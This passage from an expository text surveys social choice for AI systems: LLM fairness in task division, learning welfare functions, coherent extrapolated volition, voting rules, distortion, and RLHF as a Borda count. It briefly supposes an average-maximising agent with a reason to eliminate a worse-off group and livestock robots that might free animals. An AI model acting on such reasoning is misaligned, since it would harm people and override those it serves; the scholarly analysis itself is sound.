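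There is also some evidence that the models' aims affect how they divide the work. When Shi and colleagues promised rewards for equality or threatened penalties for inequality, fairness rose by an average of 0.08 and efficiency fell by 6 to 7 points. So the models could divide the work more equally, but didn't by default. Requiring very short explanations made their divisions less fair and more efficient.

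Even so, "utilitarian" is a misleading name for this tendency. If a recipient's welfare is the number of assignments it gets, total welfare is nearly the same whoever gets them, apart from repeat attempts after wrong answers. Maximising that total therefore gives almost no reason to favour the ablest recipients. The models favoured output, which the benchmark doesn't count as anyone's welfare.

The score is itself one choice of welfare function. If it used the square root of fairness, the efficient strategy would score about 61 and the equal one about 38, calculated from the average figures, which reverses their order. Claude Sonnet 4 would also replace DeepSeek-V3 as the highest-scoring model.

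Hosseini and Khanna (2025) give another reason to separate what a model values from how well it acts. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, they found that some models behaved very differently when they picked a division from a list instead of constructing one. The models also failed to use available money to reduce inequality.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, try to estimate a model's preferences and its decision-making flaws together. Their method fits weights on an agent's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. It also estimates how often the agent looks only one step ahead, repeats its last action or chooses without regard to the consequences. They applied it to three games about shared resources and public goods. Preferences estimated from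 15 standard tests didn't consistently predict how models played, while estimates from one game helped to predict choices in the others. A designer therefore learns more by watching a model perform a similar task than by giving it standard tests.

### Learning a rule from past decisions

If an official has made many decisions that affected a group, a program can look for the welfare function that best fits them. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, suggest doing this for public health decisions during the Covid-19 pandemic and for a charity that distributes food. They assume that the decision-maker uses a weighted power mean, which scores a profile of positive utilities as

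M = (w₁u₁ᵖ + w₂u₂ᵖ + … + wₙuₙᵖ)^(1/p)

where the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, this ranks profiles in the same way as the power family described earlier, except that p can also be above 1. The program has to find p, and the weights too if it doesn't know them.

In the first of two learning tasks, the program sees utility profiles and the score the decision-maker gives each one. Suppose the weights are equal and the decision-maker scores Plan 3, which has utilities of 10, 6 and 4. A score of 6.67 is the ordinary average, so p is 1. A score of 6.21 is the geometric mean, so p is 0, and a score of 5.81 gives a p of −1. If the utilities differ, the score rises with p, so one exact score is enough to determine p.

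Few officials give scores, so in the second task the program learns only which of two profiles the decision-maker preferred. Suppose we know only that the cluster groups chose Plan 3 from the five plans. If they used a power mean with equal weights, p must be between about −4 and 0.65. This excludes the sum and leximin, but a small gain to an agent with a utility of 2 could still count anywhere from about twice to about 100,000 times as much as the same gain to an agent with a utility of 20. A well-chosen second question can narrow the range, such as whether the groups prefer Plan 3 or a new plan that gives them 12, 5 and 4. The utilities in each plan multiply to 240, and the new plan ranks higher exactly when p is above 0. If the groups keep Plan 3, p is between −4 and 0.

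Pardeshi and colleagues prove that a program can learn the function from a manageable number of examples. If it knows the weights, the number of scores it needs doesn't depend on how many people are affected. The number of comparisons grows with the logarithm of the number of people, because in a larger group the preferred profile can switch back and forth more often as p rises. If the program must learn the weights as well, both numbers grow roughly as n log n, where n is the number of people. Going from 10 people to 1,000 then multiplies both by about 300, whereas with known weights the number of comparisons only triples. The program also needs about 1.6 times as many comparisons if a random 10% of the answers are wrong, and 25 times as many if 40% are.

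These guarantees concern finding the best fit within the power family, but the true rule may lie outside it. The groups would also have chosen Plan 3 by majority vote, by the Borda count or by maximising the sum with a floor of 4. If the weights are unknown, a weighted sum with weights in the ratio 1 to 3 to 3 also explains the choice. The program also requires everyone's utilities, which are difficult to measure. Even a perfect fit shows only how the official decided, and if the official showed favouritism, using the learned weights would repeat it in future decisions.

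### Letting participants choose the objective

Instead of inferring a rule from past choices, a designer can ask the people affected. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe, in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, let each agent report how much it dislikes inequality as well as how much it values the items. In their main example, an agent's value for an outcome is

own utility − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which others are behind)

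Both averages are taken over all the other agents, and the designer maximises the sum of these values instead of the sum of utilities.

Suppose each cluster group reports α = 0.3 and β = 0.1. Under Plan 2, B is 18 behind A and level with C, an average of 9 behind, so its value is 2 − 0.3 × 9 = −0.7. C's value is the same, and A's is 20 − 0.1 × 18 = 18.2, for a total of 16.8. Plan 3 has a total of 17.6, the highest of the five, so the groups adopt it. Compared with Plan 2, it is 0.8 better by this new standard, but the sum of utilities, which was the original standard, falls from 24 to 20.

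Shirali and colleagues prove that the relative loss grows at most in proportion to the agents' dislike of inequality, regardless of the number of agents. But one agent can bear much of the loss. A's utility falls by half in this example, and the worst individual loss can be greater in larger groups.

The designer still decides which objectives the agents may express and chooses to weight their answers equally. The agents may also have a reason to lie. If A and B report honestly, C can move the choice from Plan 3 to its favourite, Plan 5, by claiming a strong enough dislike of being behind. A group that votes on its welfare rule also needs a rule for counting the votes, and different counting rules can give different results.

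### From a common choice to a fair one

Frohlich and Oppenheimer argue that the groups' near consensus on a floor has moral weight only to the extent that the experiment made people reason impartially. The students knew their own talents, backgrounds and ambitions, so they might have favoured whatever suited people like them. To check this, Frohlich and Oppenheimer compared Polish and North American students, who differed in their motives and in several attitudes. Under the regular conditions, 9 of the 12 Polish groups that agreed on a principle chose a floor, as did all 14 North American groups in the comparison. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only 26 groups, the test could easily have missed a real effect of background.

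Better experiments could reduce that doubt, but they couldn't establish the further assumption that whatever impartial people agree on is fair. The philosopher Robert Nozick held that whether a distribution is fair depends on how people came to own what they have. If he was right, the groups need to know who earned what, and a veil that hides this keeps them from judging fairness. Someone who thinks basic needs come first can object to a floor that is too low to live on, even if every group chose it.

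Agreement among language models is even weaker evidence. Thirty groups of agents that run on the same model may all repeat one learned response, and Deck and colleagues found that results changed with the developer and the language. They also warn against treating human consensus as proof that a judgement is right. If most owners would accept a plan that leaves C with nothing, a model trained on their choices will probably recommend it, and C will still have the same complaint.

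## One agent whose decisions affect everyone

Each group sharing the cluster has an agent that reports its utilities, and a group that dislikes the result can look for computing time elsewhere. But when a single powerful agent makes decisions for a whole society, most of the people it affects have no agent of their own, few can avoid the consequences, and some have not been born yet.

A common proposal is for such an agent to follow the combined views of society. Its designers must first decide whose views count (standing), how the agent finds out what those views are (measurement) and how it combines them (aggregation). Seth Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that society has no single combined view, so what the agent finds depends on these three decisions.

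### Who has standing

Suppose an agent adopts any change that raises the sum of utilities. The table shows four invented changes, loosely based on cases that Baum discusses. For each change, the agent's decision depends on whether a particular group has standing.

| Change | Group in question | Effect on everyone else | Effect on the group | Sum with the group included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars go faster and pollute more | 250 children | +125 | −250 | −125 |
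| A region uses up its groundwater | Seven later generations | +600 | −700 | −100 |
| A farm makes its cages smaller | 1,000 hens | +100 | −200 | −100 |
| A town bans a minority from its parks | 60 people who enjoy seeing the minority suffer | −50 | +60 | +10 |

Excluding **children** under 15 leaves out about a quarter of the world's population. Baum thinks this may not matter much as long as their parents have standing, because parents care what happens to their children. But if the parents' utilities already include the children's losses, giving the children standing too counts those losses twice.

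**Future people** have weaker protection, since people tend to care less about distant generations than about their own children. In the table, each later generation loses 100, so the groundwater plan passes if the agent counts five or fewer and fails if it counts more. Baum points out that Earth may remain habitable for a few billion years, so if everyone counts equally, future people could outweigh the present population in almost any decision.

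For **animals**, Baum considers robots that manage livestock. If they learn their values only from farm managers, they may treat the animals worse than human farmhands, who may feel some sympathy. If the animals have standing too, the robots may find ways to treat them better, or even conclude that they should set them free. The designers must also decide how much an animal counts. The smaller cages pass if a unit of utility for a hen counts less than half as much as a unit for a person.

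A harmful ban raises the sum of utilities only because the sum includes people with hostile preferences. Excluding them would prevent this, but someone would have to decide who is too antisocial to count, and ideas about madness and deviance have changed a great deal over time. The designers could instead count these people but ignore only their pleasure in other people's suffering, though they would still have to judge which preferences are hostile.

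Designers can't leave such questions to the agent or to a vote, because even a vote on who may vote needs an electorate chosen beforehand. Baum gives the example of women's suffrage, which the United States and other countries adopted when men voted for it.

### Measuring and combining views

The way an agent measures people's losses can cancel the effect of giving them standing. Suppose the seven later generations have standing, but the agent discounts future losses at 3% a year because people seem to do so in their own lives. If a generation lasts 25 years, the total loss it counts falls from 700 to about 91, and the region uses up its groundwater after all. Baum cites a review of 41 studies in which people's measured discount rates ranged from −6%, which gives future losses more weight than present ones, to infinity, partly because the researchers used different methods.

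People's actions and opinions can also conflict. If an environmentalist drives fast, a car that learns from her driving will go fast, while one that uses her stated views on how people should drive will save energy. One could argue that either method measures what she really values.

Baum illustrates aggregation with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the Twitter users who talked to it. A vocal minority soon taught it to be obscene. If 90 people each send one polite message and ten people each send 20 obscene ones, the obscene messages outnumber the polite ones by 200 to 90. Counting each person once would instead favor politeness by 90 to 10.

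### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a way for an extremely capable AI system to act for humanity without following people's present, often mistaken wishes. According to LessWrong's article of the same title, the system would predict what we would wish for if we had more knowledge, could think faster, had grown up together for longer and "were more the people we wished we were". It would then look for the wishes on which these predictions converge.

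Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a system that would work out what the people who exist now would want if they knew everything it knew, could think through all the arguments as fast as it could, and had better self-knowledge and self-control. The system would act on these wishes only to the extent that most of those people would share them. The article recommends this goal only for developers who are extremely confident that they can give an AI system a complicated goal.

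Yudkowsky includes everyone because the programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". He also holds that a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60%, which requires an interpersonal comparison of strength of feeling.

Baum has two main objections. First, the proposal gives standing to humanity, which is a contestable choice. If most people would rather stay as they are than become technologically enhanced "posthumans", the system might prevent posthumans from ever existing, even though posthumans, if they had standing, might have wanted to exist. Second, more reflection doesn't always lead to better values. The philosopher David Benatar reasoned carefully from his moral intuitions to the conclusion that it is wrong to have children, which implies that humanity should die out, an outcome few people with ordinary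 moral views would want.

A supporter can reply to the first objection that every method has to decide who counts. Programmers who instead tell a system to maximise total happiness still have to decide whether it should count future people, or each copy of a program that can feel pleasure. Baum accepts this, and concludes that such decisions can matter more than whether the system follows society's views at all. The proposal is therefore no worse than its rivals in this respect, but the programmers can't avoid imposing some of their own values. Animals and future people might still benefit, but only if most people would come to agree on caring more about them if they knew more.

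### Changing the population or its views

Even after the designers have settled who has standing, other people can influence the result. Seth Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, discusses how they might do so. Suppose an agent follows the majority, and 60 people support one policy while 40 support another. The 40 could get their way by:

- killing 21 of their opponents, or preventing them from taking part;
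- persuading, deceiving or forcing 11 of them to change sides;
- making 21 copies of a program that shares their views, if AI systems have standing.

Baum imagines a country that invests in AI while its rival invests in weapons. The first country builds a powerful system that follows the views of everyone alive. The rival then kills the first country's population, so the system follows the rival's values. The case is extreme, but past killings already affect whose views are common today. Baum argues that Indigenous peoples, who tend to place more value on nonhumans and future generations, would make up a larger share of humanity without the genocide against them. An agent that counts only the living therefore gives their views less weight.

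Many ways of changing people's views are legitimate, such as education and open debate. We therefore need a standard for telling good influence from bad, and the combined views of society can't supply it because they are what the influence changes. If only the living have standing, for example, killing someone removes them from the count without violating the rule that everyone with standing should count. A democratic ban on murder would forbid the killing, but a dictatorship may have no democratic ban. Baum suggests giving the system a separate aim, such as maximising the happiness people experience, and letting it follow society's views where this doesn't greatly reduce that happiness. The designers would then have to defend that aim.

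### An autonomous policymaker

The agent itself might change the population or its members' views. Under Plan 2, the cluster groups have an average utility of 8. If C disappeared, the average for A and B would be 11, so an agent that maximised the average would have a reason to get rid of C. In their model of an AI system that sets public policy, Berdoz and Wattenhofer rule this out by assuming that the population and everyone's utility function never change.

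In the model, a state describes everyone's situation and the environment they live in. The system chooses from a finite list of actions, such as possible tax rates, and each action leads to new states with certain probabilities. The reward for an action is the expected power mean of people's utilities in the next state. The system tries to maximise

W(s₁) + γW(s₂) + γ²W(s₃) + …

on average, where W is the power mean in each successive state and γ, which is below 1, gives less weight to later states.

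The system doesn't know the true probabilities, so it relies on a world model that estimates them. It simulates possible futures and asks a random sample of people how much utility they would get in each one. Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that it can come within ε of the best possible result if, for every state and action,

D < ε²(1 − γ)⁴ / (8R²)

where D measures how far the estimated probabilities are from the true ones (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) and R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible totals.

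This condition is very strict. If γ is 0.9 and we accept a loss of up to a tenth of R, D must be below 0.000000125. For an action with a 50% chance of causing a recession and no other uncertainty, the model's estimate of that chance must then be within about 0.025 percentage points of the truth. With γ at 0.99, it must be 100 times closer. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a less accurate model might still do well, though without the theorem's guarantee. Berdoz and Wattenhofer themselves doubt that such a system could be the main way of making social decisions.

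Their theorems also do not cover the rule that maximises the lowest utility. If the system asks 900 people out of 1,000, it has a 10% chance of missing the worst-off person, and the other answers may reveal nothing about that person's situation.

A proposed fallback is to use the world model only as a filter. Another system, such as one based on a language model, suggests actions, and the filter blocks any action unless its estimated long-run welfare is high enough, with a margin for error, that a good future would probably still be possible afterwards. A less accurate world model needs a larger margin, so the filter blocks more actions and may eventually block all of them, which stops the system. But a government that stops acting during a crisis can also do harm, and the filter doesn't prevent that.

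"Safe" is also limited here because the guarantee covers only the average over possible next states. Suppose long-run welfare can range from 10 to 20 and the required minimum is 15. An action with an 80% chance of 18 and a 20% chance of 10 averages 16.4, so it counts as safe even though it could lead to the worst possible future.

These results require people to evaluate complete descriptions of society and answer honestly, although anyone who expects the system to add up the answers has a reason to exaggerate. They also assume a fixed population, so the preferences of people born later never count. Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that real preferences change, but say it isn't clear how to model this.

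### Training one model on many people's comparisons

Developers of language models already combine the views of many people, often without describing this as social choice. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses the Bradley-Terry model to fit a single score to each answer. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. Because this method assumes that everyone has the same utilities, it treats disagreement between people as if one person were choosing inconsistently.

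Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that this method ranks answers as a Borda count would. If people compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted number of wins equal to its actual number. An answer's predicted wins rise with its score, so the answers that won more comparisons get higher scores. An answer's share of wins against all the others is its Borda count on a different scale.

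Suppose 100 students use a tutoring program. The 60 advanced students slightly prefer short answers, but the 40 beginners can't follow them.

| | Short answer | Detailed answer | Rambling answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for each advanced student | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Utility for each beginner | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Total utility | 600 | 940 | 320 |

If the students compare only the short and detailed answers, and always choose the one they prefer, the short answer wins 60% of the time and gets the higher score. The program learns to give short answers, and total utility is 340 lower than it could be. The comparisons record that 40 students preferred the detailed answer, but not how much utility they lose without it.

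Adding the rambling answer changes the result. The short answer still wins 60% of its comparisons, but the detailed answer now wins 70%, because it always beats the rambling one. The developer's choice of which answers to compare can therefore determine whose preferences prevail. If the program could tell who was asking, it could give each student the answer that suits them, but it would still need a rule for decisions that affect everyone in the same way.

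### How much welfare rankings can lose

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced a measure of this loss called distortion. It is the largest possible ratio between the total utility of the best outcome and that of the outcome a voting rule selects. In the tutoring example, the ratio for the first comparison is 940 / 600, or about 1.6, but it could be much higher. If 51 people value outcome A at 0.01 and outcome B at 0, and 49 people value A at 0 and B at 1, the majority chooses A, which has a total utility of 0.51. B has a total of 49, about 96 times as much. Replacing 0.01 with a smaller number can make the ratio arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mattei (2026), in *Optimal Voting*, report that the Borda count's distortion has no upper limit either.

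Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang apply the idea to language models in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025). A developer can learn more from comparisons than from a single vote if people sometimes choose the answer they like less, because they do this more often when they care less. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and people choose as in the Bradley-Terry model, with each difference in utility multiplied by β. A higher β makes their choices more consistent. We divide the tutoring utilities by 10, so the difference between the short and detailed answers is 0.1 for advanced students and 1 for beginners.

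| β | Advanced students who choose the short answer | Beginners who choose it | All students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73% | Almost none | 44% |
| 20 | 88% | Almost none | 53% |

When β is 10, the detailed answer wins because the advanced students often choose it too. When they choose more consistently, the short answer wins and the group is worse off.

We can use this to bound the loss when there are two answers. For large β, if someone prefers an answer by d, their expected vote for it exceeds one half by at least about d/2 and at most βd/4. Let G be the total amount by which the losing side prefers its answer, and L the total for the winning side. The losing answer got no more votes than the winner, so G/2 can't be much more than βL/4. The losing answer's total utility is therefore at most about β/2 times the winner's, or 5 times when β is 10. This bound exists only because people choose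 inconsistently, and it grows without limit as they become more consistent.

### Choosing a voting rule for a welfare function

Distortion measures the worst case. Armstrong and Mattei instead ask which voting rule gives the highest welfare on average when we know how utilities are distributed but not each voter's utilities. They study rules that give an option points based on its position in each voter's ranking, and find that the best point values depend on the welfare function.

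To maximize the sum of utilities, each voter should give an option points equal to the average utility of a first, second or third choice, depending on where the voter ranks it. If there are three options and utilities are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, these averages are ¾, ½ and ¼. The steps are equal, so the best rule is the Borda count. To maximize the product, the points are the average logarithms of utility instead, which makes the step from second to third place twice as large as the step from first to second. In large groups, the best rule for raising the lowest utility is the veto rule, which gives a point for every position except last, and the best rule for raising the highest is plurality voting, which gives a point only for first place.

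The next table applies these rules to the three tutoring answers, with the points rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Aim | Points for first, second and third place | Short | Detailed | Rambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest utility | 1, 1, 0 | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| Product | 1, ⅔, 0 | 60 | 80 | 27 |
| Sum | 1, ½, 0 | 60 | 70 | 20 |
| Highest utility | 1, 0, 0 | 60 | 40 | 0 |

In simulations with 100 voters and 20 options, Armstrong and Mattei found that no standard set of points was close to the best for every welfare function and every distribution of utilities. A designer who collects only rankings therefore still has to choose a welfare function, at least implicitly.

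Their proofs assume that voters' utilities are independent of one another and that no option is expected in advance to be better than the others. Real groups rarely fit this description. The beginners in the tutoring example all have the same needs, so the theorems don't cover them. When the simulations placed voters and options at random positions in a space and had voters prefer nearby options, the best points were often quite different from those the theory predicts.

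### Moral and social aggregation

In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) distinguish between moral aggregation, which combines the considerations that bear on a decision (such as privacy, fairness and harm), and social aggregation, which combines the judgements of different people.

Their example is a program that decides whether to remove a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child in a war. Removing it respects the child's dignity, while leaving it up preserves a historical document that they assume is in the public domain. If the program counts the considerations in favour of each option, leaving the photograph up wins by two to one. If it uses only the most decisive consideration for each option, both may rate poorly, because removing the photograph suppresses history and leaving it up exposes the child.

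If the developers asked users what to do instead of choosing between these methods themselves, each user would have to weigh dignity against history, and the developers would still have to decide whom to ask and how to count the answers. Baum and Slavkovik conclude that social aggregation only moves the moral choice elsewhere, where it is often harder to see. They don't reject aggregation, but they want designers to state their assumptions and let people challenge them.

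They also argue that some decisions should stay with individuals. Someone who objects to nudity may want their own phone to hide it, and a policy based on everyone's views would override that wish. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that even this modest freedom can conflict with the Pareto condition. Suppose a photograph can be shown to Ann, to Bob or to neither. Ann most wants nobody to see it, but would rather see it herself than let Bob see it. Bob most wants Ann to see it, but would rather see it himself than have nobody see it.

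Suppose an agent can show an item to Ann, to Bob or to nobody. Ann would rather nobody saw it than see it herself, and Bob would rather see it than have nobody see it. If each decides about their own phone, the agent has to rank Bob seeing it above nobody seeing it, and nobody seeing it above Ann seeing it. So it ranks Bob seeing it above Ann seeing it, although both of them prefer the reverse. The conflict arises because each cares about what the other sees. An agent that respects individual choice therefore has to ignore some of these preferences, or sometimes accept an outcome when everyone prefers another.
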